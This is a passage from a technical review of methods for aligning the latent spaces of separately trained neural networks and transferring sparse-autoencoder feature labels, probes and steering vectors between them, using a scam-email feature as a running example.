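Maiorca also describes a way to turn relative representations back into ordinary vectors. Let the rows of N_A and N_B be the anchors in each network, scaled to length one. A vector x of length one in A has cosines N_A x with A's anchors. The vector in B whose cosines with B's anchors are closest to these is N_B⁺N_A x, where N_B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of N_B. This map is also linear and has the same weakness, because nearly parallel anchors make the pseudo-inverse unstable. In Maiorca's tests, a stable inverse mattered more than a large number of anchors.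 Classifiers were 3 to 20 percentage points less accurate on the translated vectors than on vectors from their own encoders.

All these scores measure whether a classifier still works, which it can do even when the map is inaccurate. In a comparison of autoencoders trained on MNIST, the nearest-rotation variant produced vectors with an average cosine of 0.79 to the correct ones, against 0.94 for the affine map, yet the reconstruction error was 0.02 for both. Maiorca likewise warns that two networks can be stitched together successfully without being similar overall, because the test depends only on the parts of the geometry that the task uses. For example, a stitched spam classifier could work well even if the map sent A's scam direction to B's direction for unwanted mail in general.

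### When a rotation is too strict

In *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, Lähner and Moeller reached a different conclusion from Maiorca and colleagues. They compared a linear map with a rigid one (a rotation plus a shift) on autoencoders trained on images. The table shows the reconstruction error for MNIST after mapping from one training run to another with randomly chosen anchors.

| Dimensions | Anchors | Own decoder | Rigid | Linear |
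|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.514 | 0.705 | 0.560 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.483 | 0.539 | 0.483 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.476 | 0.551 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.473 | 0.522 | 0.480 |

The linear map was better in every case. Even with the entire training set as anchors, the rigid map's error at 50 dimensions was still 0.536, compared with 0.485 for the linear map. Lähner and Moeller traced much of the rigid map's poor performance at this size to one autoencoder that matched badly with all the others. This suggests that a rotation may work for most training runs but fail for a particular one.

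The gap between the rigid and linear maps' errors was wider when the networks had different architectures. For a convolutional autoencoder and a fully connected one, both trained on pictures of clothing, the rigid map's error was 2 to 7.5 times the linear map's. Even the linear map's error was well above that of either network alone.

Giving the map too much freedom also increased the error when there were few anchors. Lähner and Moeller tried a small neural network as the map, so that it could bend the space as well as stretch it. With the full training set, it was about as good as the linear map at 50 dimensions. With 100 anchors, its error was between 0.67 and 0.77, far higher than the rigid map's.

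Lähner and Moeller's comparison puts rotations at somewhat of a disadvantage because the rigid map has no scale factor. If one network's activations are twice as large as the other's, a rigid map fails even when all the angles agree. Maiorca and colleagues scaled every coordinate first, which lets the Procrustes map stretch somewhat. They also used about one anchor per dimension in their classification tests, whereas Lähner and Moeller used at least two in all their random-anchor tests. When Maiorca and colleagues used two anchors per dimension on autoencoders, the linear map matched or slightly beat the Procrustes map on all four datasets. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they appear to.

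### Choosing between them when anchors are few

A rotation's error comes mainly from the stretches it cannot represent, and more anchors do not reduce it. A linear map's error comes mainly from noise, and more anchors do reduce it. If A has d dimensions and the n anchors follow a normal distribution, a standard result in statistics says that noise adds, on average,

σ²d / (n − d − 1)

to the squared error of the least-squares map in each of B's coordinates. Here σ² is the part of B's variation that no linear map can predict, and n must be larger than d + 1. With 768 dimensions, this is about 25σ² for 800 anchors, σ² for 1,536 and 0.11σ² for 7,680. It fits both the sharp drop near 768 anchors and the good results with two or more anchors per dimension.

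Let b be the squared error per coordinate that a rotation makes because it cannot stretch. Ignoring the noise in the rotation itself, the linear map is better when

n > d + 1 + dσ²/b

For A's 2,000 dimensions, the engineer would need about 4,000 anchors if b equals σ², and about 10,000 if b is a quarter of σ². Ridge regression reduces the number needed. With two text models, the engineer can easily get either number of anchors by running more emails through both, so an affine map with a ridge penalty is the natural choice. With fewer anchors, a rotation with scaling is usually safer.

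With fewer than d anchors, the formula no longer applies, and results depend on how each method treats the directions that the anchors don't cover. Lähner and Moeller tested this case using the average vectors of the ten digit classes as anchors. The linear map still had a lower error than the rigid map with 30 dimensions (0.66 against 0.73), but a higher one with 50 (0.75 against 0.66).

The engineer with only 50 anchors could reduce both spaces to their 20 strongest directions before fitting a linear map. Noise would then add only about 0.7σ² per coordinate, but the map would ignore every weaker direction, and a feature active on few emails may well be one of them. To choose a method, the engineer can fit each candidate on 40 anchors and compare the candidates on the other ten, repeating this with different splits because ten emails give a noisy score.

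### Matching the shapes of the two graphs

When anchors are very scarce, the unpaired vectors can help again. Fumero, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Functional Maps*, combine the neighbour graphs of manifold alignment with a fitted linear map. Their method works as follows:

1. Build a neighbour graph for each network and compute the lowest eigenvectors of its graph Laplacian. In most of their tests they used 50.
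2. For each anchor, record the distance from every point in A's graph to the anchor, and do the same in B's graph.
3. Write each list of distances as a weighted sum of the eigenvectors, which reduces it to 50 numbers.
4. Find a 50-by-50 matrix C that turns A's numbers into B's for every anchor.
5. Use C to match the points of the two graphs, then fit a Procrustes map to all the matched pairs.

With F_A and F_B holding the numbers from step 3, C minimises

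‖CF_A − F_B‖² + αρ_L(C) + βρ_f(C)

Five anchors give only 250 equations for the 2,500 entries of C, so the penalties must determine the rest. ρ_L discourages C from mixing eigenvectors with very different eigenvalues, because a smooth pattern in one network should correspond to a similarly smooth pattern in the other. ρ_f encourages C to preserve the products of the distance lists with other functions, which extracts more information from each anchor.

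On the three-point chains from the earlier example, an anchor at one end determines the signs in C. The points' distances to the anchor are (0, 1, 2) in both chains, but the software may return the smoothest eigenvector as (1, 0, −1) for one chain and (−1, 0, 1) for the other. In that case, the distances have weights of opposite sign on the two eigenvectors, so the corresponding entry of C must be −1.

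If C is orthogonal, it serves the same purpose as the rotation in Wang and Mahadevan's Procrustes alignment of manifolds. If C is not orthogonal, it can also correct some differences in shape between the two graphs.

Bertalan, Dietrich and Kevrekidis (2020) had already applied a similar idea to neural networks in *Transformations between deep neural networks*. They computed coordinates for each network from random walks on its activations, then used a few known pairs to find the rotation between the two sets of coordinates. They also removed the stretching that an ordinary Procrustes map cannot correct. To do this, they took a small cloud of similar inputs around each input and measured how widely the network spread the cloud's activations. If the network stretches a direction threefold, the cloud becomes three times as wide in that direction, so dividing distances by that width cancels the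 stretch. Their examples were small, such as networks for simple functions and images of a rotating horse. It is much less clear what a cloud of slightly different inputs would be for emails.

Fumero and colleagues tested latent functional maps on the same two sets of word vectors that Moschella and colleagues had used. The mean reciprocal rank was above 0.8 with five anchors, and reached 0.99 with 300 anchors and an added Procrustes map. In stitching tests with 5 or 10 anchors, their method beat a plain Procrustes map on every dataset. Maiorca later reported that the plain map needed 50 anchors to catch up on MNIST and on a set of news articles, and 500 on CIFAR-100. With more anchors than that, 50 eigenvectors are too few to describe the finer differences between points.

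The word test was easier than the engineer's problem in one respect, because every point had a true counterpart. Fumero and colleagues built both graphs from the same 2,000 words, although the method still had to find most of the matches. They acknowledge that the method is not designed for partial matches, and Maiorca still lists this as a limitation in 2026. If only A's graph contained scam emails, the distances and eigenvectors would differ between the networks in ways that C cannot correct.

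The number of eigenvectors is also hard to choose. In the word test, the mean reciprocal rank rose above 0.6 only with more than 25 eigenvectors. The low eigenvectors describe patterns that vary smoothly across the graph, such as broad topics. A feature that is active on a few scattered emails has little weight on these eigenvectors, so C could map "business correspondence" from A to B fairly accurately but lose "online scams and fraudulent emails" almost entirely.

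## How many anchors are enough, and does unpaired data help?

The engineer's anchors are 50 shared emails, which cover only a small part of A's 2,000-dimensional latent space. How much this matters depends on whether the concept lies in that part and on how much the unpaired vectors can compensate for the limited coverage.

### What the anchors leave open

Suppose B's latent space is an exact rotation of A's. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) proves that anchors spanning r of the k dimensions determine the rotation on those r dimensions, but that any rotation or reflection of the other k − r dimensions fits the anchors equally well.

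A rotation in n dimensions has n(n − 1)/2 free parameters, which is 499,500 for 1,000 dimensions. With 100 anchors, the rotation of the remaining 900 dimensions is still undetermined, which leaves 404,550 of those parameters free.

On average, a tenth of a random direction's squared length lies in the space that 100 anchors span. A Procrustes map sends the component inside that space to the right place and the rest to an arbitrary one, so the expected cosine between the mapped direction and the correct one is only 0.1. Mapping the rest to zero instead raises the cosine to about √0.1, or 0.32.

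Real activations are easier to cover because they vary mostly along a few directions. Suppose 50 directions carry 90% of the variation among emails, and the other 950 share the remaining 10%. If the emails follow a normal distribution, 100 random anchors cover, by squared length, about 91% of a strong direction and 83% of a typical new email, but only 6% of a weak direction. The engineer could then map most emails fairly well and still know almost nothing about where a weak direction goes.

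A rare concept's direction may well be weak, and a random set of anchors may include no examples of the concept. If one email in 200 is a scam, a random set of 100 emails has a 61% chance of containing no scams, and a set of 500 has an 8% chance.

Noise increases the number of anchors needed. The same theorem shows that once the anchors sufficiently outnumber the dimensions, the error of a Procrustes map shrinks in proportion to σ√(k/m), where m is the number of anchors and σ is the size of the noise. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many anchors.

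Some methods use far fewer anchors. *Platonic Reasoning* (2026) fits a linear map from an existing encoder to a text network with only ten pairs. But it first trains that text network on unpaired text in a way that makes the two easy to align. An engineer whose two networks already exist can't do this.

### Three ways to use unpaired data

Three recent methods add unpaired data to a few hundred or a few thousand anchors. Their developers tested them mainly on matching photographs with captions, using one network trained on images and another on text.

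Yacobi, Talmon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Shared Representations from Unpaired Data*, introduced SUE, which is the closest of the three to manifold alignment:

1. Build a neighbour graph for each network separately, and train a small network to compute the graph's smoothest coordinates. This network can also place new points.
2. Use the anchors to line up the two sets of coordinates. SUE does this with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear combinations of each set that correlate most strongly across the pairs.
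3. Train another small network to adjust one cloud of points until both clouds have the same overall distribution. This step needs no pairs.

Computing the coordinates separately avoids the failure that the eigenvalue rule describes for joint graphs. Retrieval depends mostly on the first two steps. In a test with 500 pairs, the correct image ranked in the top ten of 400 for 32.75% of captions, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The rate fell to 30.25% without step 3, 5.5% without step 2 and 4.75% without step 1.

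Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *SOTAlign*, begin with a map fitted to the anchors and then improve it:

1. Fit a linear map from each network into a shared space, using CCA on the anchors. These maps are the "teacher".
2. Apply the teacher to a batch of unpaired images and texts, and compute the optimal transport plan between them.
3. Train two new maps that match the anchors and also lead to a similar transport plan on the unpaired batch.

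The new maps only have to agree with the teacher's transport plan, which describes which images match which texts. Roschmann and colleagues compared this with a version that also had to copy the teacher's similarities, using 10,000 pairs and a million unpaired images and texts. The correct match came first 21.5% of the time with the teacher alone, 23.5% when the maps copied its similarities, and 30.3% when they copied only its transport plan. A teacher fitted to limited data is only roughly right, so maps that copy it too closely also copy its mistakes.

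AnchorDOT, the method of Kordes and Dorent, has four steps:

1. Compute the relative representation of every unpaired image and text.
2. Correct for anchors that resemble each other, which would otherwise count the same property several times.
3. Match the entire pool of images to the entire pool of texts by optimal transport.
4. Train two small maps to reproduce this matching, with the anchors as extra examples whose match is certain.

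After the last step, the engineer can place a new email without solving the transport problem again.

### The comparison at 500 anchors

Kordes and Dorent ran these methods with the same networks and the same 500 anchors, and tested each on 400 unseen pairs. The table shows how often the first result was correct, in per cent. Flickr30k and COCO are sets of captioned photographs, and the last column is for finding a molecule's description. "Anchors only" trains AnchorDOT's final maps on the anchors alone. ASIF, an earlier method, uses relative representations with a nearest-neighbour search and no training.

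| Method | Uses unpaired data | Flickr30k, image to text | COCO, image to text | Molecule to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors only | no | 22.05 | 14.60 | 16.10 |
| ASIF | no | 10.35 | 15.15 | 8.40 |
| SUE | yes | 7.80 | 9.90 | 3.25 |
| SOTAlign | yes | 35.60 | 30.50 | 20.30 |
| AnchorDOT | yes | 36.55 | 29.05 | 22.10 |

Unpaired data clearly helped SOTAlign and AnchorDOT. On Flickr30k, the two differ by about four photographs out of 400, less than the typical variation between runs. ASIF needs far more anchors than either. Its developers used 1.6 million pairs, and with 10,000 it classified only 18% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

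These 500 anchors could span the image network's whole latent space, which had about 384 dimensions. The gains in the table therefore come mostly from reducing noise, and they provide little evidence about whether unpaired data can fill in directions that no anchor covers. Matching the same ratio for A's 2,000 dimensions would take about 2,600 anchors.

In Kordes and Dorent's rerun, SUE did worse than an anchors-only baseline, which ignores unpaired data. Yacobi and colleagues had reported the opposite on Flickr30k with 500 pairs, where SUE scored 4.25% and the anchors-only baseline scored 3.00%. SUE scored higher in the rerun than in the original test, so the reversal is due to a much stronger baseline. Kordes and Dorent used a single linear layer, while Yacobi and colleagues used a multilayer network, which can easily overfit 500 pairs.

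SUE also kept only eight coordinates, according to Roschmann and colleagues, who tested SOTAlign with the same limit. On Flickr30k, the share of images for which SOTAlign ranked the correct caption in the first five fell from 59.8% to 48.5%, but SUE's published figure was 19.8%. The small number of coordinates therefore explains only part of SUE's lower score.

The type of coordinate probably matters too. On COCO, SUE ranked the correct caption first less often than the baseline did (9.9% against 14.6%), but ranked it in the top ten slightly more often (55.8% against 55.0%). One would expect this from the smoothest coordinates of a graph, which describe broad patterns and so help find the right neighbourhood more than the exact caption. Kordes and Dorent's related explanation is that SUE needs the two networks to agree on local distances, whereas Gröger and colleagues found agreement only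 on which points are neighbours.

### What this means for two text models

Across several pairs of vision and language networks, Roschmann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the overlap of the two networks' nearest neighbours before alignment and SOTAlign's accuracy afterwards. Two text models share far more neighbours, so every method in the table should do better on them. SUE might gain the most, because it depends entirely on the two graphs being alike. But similar inputs do not guarantee good results. When Yacobi and colleagues tried SUE on outlines and photographs of shoes with 50 pairs, the correct photograph was among the first ten of 400 only about 25% of the time.

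The anchors-only baseline should improve as well, which leaves less for unpaired data to add. Speech and text may be a better guide here than photographs and captions, because a recording and its transcript contain the same words. With 1,000 pairs, CCA alone found the correct transcript for 72.4% of recordings, out of about 2,600. SOTAlign also used 100,000 unpaired recordings and texts, and reached 78.4%.

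*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found that a rotation could align language models trained separately on different languages. The alignment was better for larger models, more training data and more closely related languages. In one experiment, the researchers rotated an activation from an English model and inserted it into a German model that was completing a sentence about a capital city. In most cases, the German model then gave the capital from the English sentence. A rotation can therefore transfer specific content between text models, at least for a common type of fact.

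### When the benefit fades

On Flickr30k, AnchorDOT's advantage over the anchors-only baseline disappeared at about 8,000 pairs, where both methods ranked the correct match in the top ten about 90% of the time. With 500 anchors, increasing the unpaired pool from 100 to 30,000 items raised this rate from 63% to 80%.

Roschmann and colleagues varied the number of pairs from 100 to 100,000, with a million unpaired images and a million unpaired texts. SOTAlign gained the most, up to 10 percentage points, between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, and needed about a quarter as many pairs as a supervised baseline to reach the same accuracy. With 100 pairs, both methods failed. Unpaired data still helped at 10,000 pairs in this experiment, but no longer helped at 8,000 pairs on Flickr30k. One likely reason is that this experiment had 100 unpaired images per pair at 10,000 pairs, while the Flickr30k pool had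 fewer than four items per pair at 8,000.

The failure with 100 pairs also depends on the test. When Roschmann and colleagues trained on 100 COCO pairs and searched only 400 COCO items, SOTAlign ranked the correct caption in the top five for 35.8% of images. In their main experiment, the pairs came from web pages and the test images from COCO, with many more candidates.

Unpaired data has to resemble the anchors to be useful. With 10,000 pairs from the web, the supervised baseline found the correct COCO image for 21.0% of captions. Adding unpaired images and texts from the same source raised this to 26.5%. Adding ImageNet photographs and Wikipedia text instead gave 20.7%, slightly below the baseline.

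The unpaired items in one pool do not need counterparts in the other. Kordes and Dorent varied the share of unpaired images whose captions were also in the pool from 0% to 100%, and accuracy hardly changed. This is encouraging for an engineer who has A's vectors for old emails and B's vectors for recent ones. But the two pools in that experiment contained the same mix of subjects, and the engineer's pools would not if a filter had removed the scams from one of them.

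### Hubness

AnchorDOT matches the two pools by optimal transport because a nearest-neighbour search suffers from hubness. In high dimensions, a few points, called hubs, are the nearest neighbours of many others. Suppose three emails have these similarities across the two networks, and the correct matches are on the diagonal:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| a2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
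| a3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

All three of A's vectors have b1 as their nearest neighbour, so a nearest-neighbour search gets two of them wrong. Optimal transport lets b1 take only one unit of mass. Under that limit, the correct matches have the highest total similarity, 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.2. If b1 were the centre of a group labelled "scams", a nearest-neighbour search would have given that label to all three vectors.

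*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) traces alignment with few or no pairs to word translation between languages, where hubness was already a problem. Researchers in that field developed two quick corrections. The inverted softmax rescales the similarities so that every candidate receives the same total. CSLS lowers the similarity between two points if either one is close to many points in the other space. Optimal transport can start from the same table as the inverted softmax, but it alternates between rescaling the rows and the columns until both the row and column totals are right.

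Kordes and Dorent compared these on 400 image-caption pairs from Flickr30k. They counted how often each item appeared in another item's first ten results and measured the skewness of these counts, which is high when a few items appear very often. The table gives the results for both directions of search.

| Matching rule | Skewness | Correct match in first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 2.40 and 1.52 | 67% and 64% |
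| Inverted softmax | 1.68 and 2.18 | 76–77% |
| CSLS | 1.12 and 0.66 | 76–77% |
| Optimal transport | 0.32 and 0.37 | 80% and 80% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the quick corrections. The test also suited optimal transport, because each of the 400 images had exactly one caption. For pools with different mixes of subjects, Kordes and Dorent suggest unbalanced transport instead.

### Aligning without any anchors

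Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, aligned text encoders without any paired data. A text encoder turns a whole passage into one vector. Their method, vec2vec, trains a network to translate vectors from one encoder's space into another's. The network is trained to make translated vectors hard to tell from real ones, to preserve their similarities to each other, and to recover the original vector when it is translated there and back.

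Vec2vec was trained on a million passages embedded by each encoder, with no passage in both sets. It was then used to translate the vectors of new passages. When the two encoders were built on different base networks, the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated vector was the right one 82–100% of the time. When they were built on the same base network, their vectors matched almost perfectly even without translation.

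Training was unreliable. For one pair of encoders with different base networks, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy, and the main results use the best of several runs. An engineer would need a way to recognise a good run, and even a few anchors could be enough for that. The method also needs a lot of data. Accuracy was 1% with 10,000 vectors from one of the encoders and 81% with 50,000.

The same translators did much worse on unfamiliar text. When Jha and colleagues applied them to medical records, accuracy between encoders with different base networks fell to 1–60%. They also looked for the ten disease descriptions, out of 2,673, that were closest to each translated record. At least one of the ten was correct for 9–36% of records, compared with 76–100% when a single encoder processed both the records and the descriptions. A translator trained on ordinary emails could likewise do poorly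 on scams.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, repeated the main experiment with a much simpler method and only 60,000 passages, including those used for testing:

1. Divide each encoder's vectors into 20 clusters.
2. Match the clusters by comparing the similarities among one encoder's cluster centres with those among the other's.
3. Use the matched centres as makeshift anchors, and describe every vector by its similarities to them. Repeat the first two steps 30 times and combine the descriptions.
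4. Pair each vector with the average of the 50 vectors in the other space whose descriptions are most similar, and fit a Procrustes map.
5. Apply the map, find new neighbours, and refit it, 50 to 100 times.

The closest candidate was correct 96–100% of the time. A run took less than ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec took between one and seven days on a GPU. Since the final map is linear and close to a rotation, its accuracy is strong evidence that these text encoders share a geometry.

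The translated vectors themselves were less accurate, with an average cosine between 0.49 and 0.71 with the correct vectors after subtracting the mean vector. Random vectors in 768 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so 0.5 is enough to pick the right passage out of thousands. But at a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of the translated vector's squared length lies along the correct vector. A translation can therefore match nearly every input correctly and still have a large error in any particular direction.

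These encoders were also unusually well suited to alignment, because their developers had trained them all to place passages with similar meanings close together. The activations inside the engineer's two language models may have less in common.

Kordes and Dorent tried three anchor-free methods on images and text, including Gromov–Wasserstein matching, and got almost random results. They concluded that the two networks share too little structure to align without pairs. Their results are weak evidence for this, because Gromov–Wasserstein matching can fail even when the shared structure exists. In Jha and colleagues' tests, it and other transport methods almost never found the right match between text encoders with different base networks, even when both sides contained exactly the same passages, but vec2vec succeeded on those encoders.

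Two networks alone may also provide too weak a signal. *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) reports that combining several image encoders and several text encoders makes alignment reliable without image-text pairs. Encoders of the same kind can process the same inputs, so they are easy to align with each other. The method then has to find only one map without image-text pairs, the one between the combined image space and the combined text space.

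### Choosing anchors and adding more

Kordes and Dorent picked their anchors at random. They suggest that choosing anchors carefully could help in fields such as medical imaging, where an expert has to make each pair.

The choice of pairs can matter a lot. When Roschmann and colleagues replaced the supervised baseline's 10,000 web pairs with 10,000 pairs from COCO, it found the correct COCO image for 30.7% of captions. This improved retrieval more than the million unpaired images and texts had. But accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs fell from 35.6% to 21.8%.

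An engineer who wants to transfer one concept should therefore choose anchors with that concept in mind. Near-duplicates add almost nothing to the space the anchors span, so it helps to cluster A's vectors and take a few emails from each cluster. For the scam feature, the engineer should add varied scams and some aggressive but honest adverts. Without the adverts, the anchors may not show how B separates fraud from pushy selling.

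An engineer who cannot collect more anchors can sometimes extend a small set by bootstrapping, which means using a rough alignment to guess new pairs and then refitting the map. Kordes and Dorent describe an early version by Cannistraci and colleagues, who find new anchors by optimal transport between relative representations and tested the method only within one type of data and between languages. Dar's method bootstraps from no anchors, and refitting raised the average cosine from 0.22–0.44 to 0.48–0.70.

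Bootstrapping works less well for rare concepts. Dar's method averages 50 neighbours for each guessed pair. If B's pool contains only 20 scams, at least 30 of the 50 neighbours of any scam from A must be other emails, so the method pairs the scam with a mixture. Refitting can then reinforce the error, because the new map sends scams towards that mixture, where the next round finds similar neighbours. The engineer can hold back some real anchors to check whether the guessed pairs improve the map, but this will reveal a problem with scams only if some of those anchors are scams.

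## How does a concept label cross the map?

Even with a good alignment between the two latent spaces, the label "online scams and fraudulent emails" still belongs to a feature of A. To transfer it to B, the engineer can copy the label from A's emails to the matched emails in B, map the feature's direction into B's space, or map A's whole SAE with all its labels.

### Copying labels between points

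A's SAE gives each old email a score for the scam feature. In the joint embedding, each of B's vectors can take the average score of the nearest vectors from A. Wang and Mahadevan, in *Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation Using Manifold Alignment*, instead fit a regression to the first dataset's labels in the shared coordinates. They then add a second regression that corrects the first using the few labels available in the other dataset. They tested this on 9,394 news documents, describing half with one topic model and half with another. With labels for 5% of the second half, the method predicted categories better than a model trained on that half alone.

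Passing the scores through the embedding affects the result. Suppose the scam scores in A are 0, 9 and 10 in the earlier example, which had two chains of three points with anchors at both ends. In the one-dimensional embedding, b2 has the same position as a2, so it gets a2's score of 9. If the engineer instead spreads scores along the edges of the joint graph, b2 gets the average of its neighbours b1 and b3, which is 5. The score of a2 doesn't affect b2 here because only the anchors connect the two chains.

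Either way, the engineer ends up with scored emails in B. To monitor or steer B, the engineer also needs a direction.

### Moving a direction

Suppose h_B = Mh_A for every email, where M is an invertible matrix. Steering A adds a vector v to its activation, and

M(h_A + v) = Mh_A + Mv

so the matching push in B is Mv. If the map also has a shift, the shift cancels.

A probe w computes the score w′h_A. To get the same score from B's activation, substitute h_A = M⁻¹h_B:

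w′h_A = w′M⁻¹h_B = ((M⁻¹)′w)′h_B

The probe therefore becomes (M⁻¹)′w, the inverse transpose of M applied to w.

For example, let M = [1, 1; 0, 1], so that h_B = (h₁ + h₂, h₂). Suppose h₁ measures how pushy an email is, h₂ measures how fraudulent it is, and v = w = (0, 1) in A.

| | Correct vector in B | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Mv = (1, 1) | raises h₂ by 1 and leaves h₁ alone |
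| Probe | (M⁻¹)′w = (0, 1) | reads h₂ |

If the engineer sends the probe through M as well, it becomes (1, 1) and computes (h₁ + h₂) + h₂ = h₁ + 2h₂. A pushy but honest advert with h_A = (3, 0) then scores 3, higher than a polite scam with h_A = (0, 1), which scores 2. The opposite mistake, steering B along (0, 1), makes an email more fraudulent but also less pushy, because it is equivalent to steering A along (−1, 1).

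The mistake is easy to make because software stores both vectors as lists of the same length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that no fixed rule for turning probes into steering vectors remains valid under every invertible change of coordinates. Even the cosine between the two depends on the coordinates. In the example, v and w are identical in A but have a cosine of 0.71 in B. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise treats measuring a concept with a probe and changing it with a steering vector as separate claims, which agree only under a suitable inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles.

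For a rotation or reflection, M⁻¹ = M′, so (M⁻¹)′ = M and the two rules give the same result. If the map also scales everything by a factor s, the two results still point the same way, but one is s times as long as before and the other 1/s times. This gives the Procrustes map a practical advantage over an affine map, which requires one vector to find units that match a concept and another to steer towards it. Puri and colleagues use the Procrustes map to turn a query made of labelled SAE features into a single vector in the new network, which they use for both tasks.

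Removing a concept correctly requires both the probe and the steering vector. Researchers usually subtract an activation's component along the steering direction, which uses one vector both to measure the concept and to change it. For example, an email with h_A = (3, 1) has h_B = (4, 1). Removing the component along the moved steering vector, (1, 1), leaves (1.5, −1.5), which corresponds to (3, −1.5) in A, so the fraud value is −1.5 instead of zero. The correct method is to measure the concept with the moved probe, which gives 1, and subtract that multiple of the moved steering vector. This leaves (3, 0), which corresponds to (3, 0) in A, so the fraud value is zero.

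### When the map has no inverse

A has 2,000 dimensions and B has 4,000, so M is not square and has no inverse. The engineer can fit a second map N from B to A, so that h_A ≈ Nh_B, and use N′w as the probe on B. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) move probes this way in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They train both maps together and add a penalty when the maps fail to undo each other. If the maps were fitted as separate regressions, noise would make them poor inverses, because each regression shrinks its predictions towards the average.

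The strength of a steering vector may also need to change, since activations in B can be much larger than in A. Chen and colleagues rescale the moved vector to length one, then use B's activations on examples of the concept to set its strength.

Another option is to map A's labelled examples into B and rebuild the tool there, as Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) do in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. If the tool is the difference between two class averages, this gives Mv again, apart from a rescaling of the mapped activations. The same difference can also serve as a probe, but its scores change, in the example from h₂ in A to h₁ + 2h₂ in B. It may still separate the classes, because it is the probe that B's own class averages would give.

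Linear discriminant analysis avoids this by correcting for how the coordinates vary together. Its probe is w = Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. Since B's covariance is MΣM′, rebuilding the probe in B gives

(MΣM′)⁻¹Mδ = (M⁻¹)′Σ⁻¹δ

which is exactly the rule for probes.

An engineer who has only a probe can also derive a steering direction from it. Brain-imaging researchers use the formula a = Σw, where Σ is now the covariance of all the inputs, to turn a classifier's weights w into the pattern a that carries the signal, as *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* explains. Multiplying by M transfers this pattern to the other network, just as it transfers a steering vector. The pattern also includes anything correlated with the concept. If pushiness and fraud both have variance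 1 and their covariance is 0.5, the fraud probe (0, 1) gives the pattern (0.5, 1), so steering along it makes emails pushier as well as more fraudulent.

All of these rules depend on the map being accurate along the direction they are applied to. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the two networks are linearly related on the relevant inputs, a ridge map's expected error on that direction comes only from the part of the direction that the map's training inputs do not cover.

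### From matched points to a direction

A non-linear joint manifold embedding covers only the vectors in its graph. Steering creates a new vector, h_B + v, that is not in the graph, so the engineer needs something beyond the embedding to get a direction. The linear version does provide a map, but Wang and Mahadevan point out that it translates only the information that the shared space keeps.

The simplest addition is a probe. The engineer copies the scam scores to B's emails and fits a regression that predicts them from B's original activations. This gives a reading direction in B's own coordinates, so the engineer doesn't need to convert it. For a steering vector, the engineer can again take a difference of averages, between B's activations on high-scoring and low-scoring emails.

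Random mistakes in the copied labels do limited harm. If a random fifth of each group belongs in the other, the steering vector, which is the difference between the groups' averages, shrinks to 60% of its true length but keeps its direction. Systematic mistakes are worse because they can change the direction. Suppose scams differ from ordinary emails by (1, 1) in pushiness and fraud, and honest adverts differ by (1, 0). If half of the emails labelled as scams are really adverts, the steering vector becomes (1, 0.5) and changes pushiness twice as much as fraud.

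The other addition is a local linear map. Choose a matched pair a₀ and b₀, take the matched pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ) closest to it, and find the matrix J that minimises

Σ ‖J(aᵢ − a₀) − (bᵢ − b₀)‖²

Near that email, the map sends a direction v in A to Jv in B. The matched pairs determine J only along directions in which the nearby emails differ, so Jv is unreliable when v is a steering vector that points away from the data.

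J can also change from point to point. Suppose A stores the time of year as a single number, while B stores it as a point on a circle. In B, the direction for "later in the year" is (0, 1) at the point (1, 0) but (−1, 0) a quarter of the way round, so no single direction means "later" everywhere on the circle.

This extra flexibility may rarely be necessary for language models. Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 models from five families and found that linear maps fitted to small neighbourhoods predicted activations no better than one map for the whole space. So if the engineer has enough reliable matches, a single affine map fitted to all of them is a sensible first choice.

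### Moving a whole SAE

Moving one direction at a time would be slow for thousands of labelled features. Chen and colleagues move the whole SAE by sending B's activation to A, applying A's SAE, and sending the result back. Let the two maps be

h_A ≈ Nh_B + n, and h_B ≈ Mh_A + m

A's SAE computes f = σ(Ex + b) and x̂ = Df + c. Replacing x with Nh_B + n gives

f = σ(E(Nh_B + n) + b) = σ(ENh_B + (En + b))

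and sending the reconstruction to B gives

ĥ_B = M(Df + c) + m = MDf + (Mc + m)

This is another SAE, with these parts:

- encoder EN, with shift En + b
- decoder MD, with shift Mc + m

The encoder uses the map from B to A, and the decoder uses the map from A to B. This matches the rules for single directions, because each row of E is a probe and each column of D is a steering vector. The features keep their order, so feature 700 in the new SAE takes the label of feature 700 in A.

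The new feature is active on one of B's emails exactly when A's feature would be active on the activation that N produces, so errors in N become errors in the label. Even uniform shrinkage can matter, because σ sets small values to zero. If a feature should reach 1.2 and needs a value above 1 to be active, a map that shrinks the value by a fifth leaves it at 0.96, and the feature stays inactive.

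The new SAE also has a rank limit. N turns B's 4,000 numbers into 2,000, so there are at least 2,000 dimensions of B in which a change has no effect on any transferred feature. Every column of MD lies in the range of M, which has at most 2,000 dimensions. Adding features does not change these limits. If A had one dimension and B had two, a million transferred features would all depend on the same combination of B's two numbers, and their decoder vectors would all lie along the same line.

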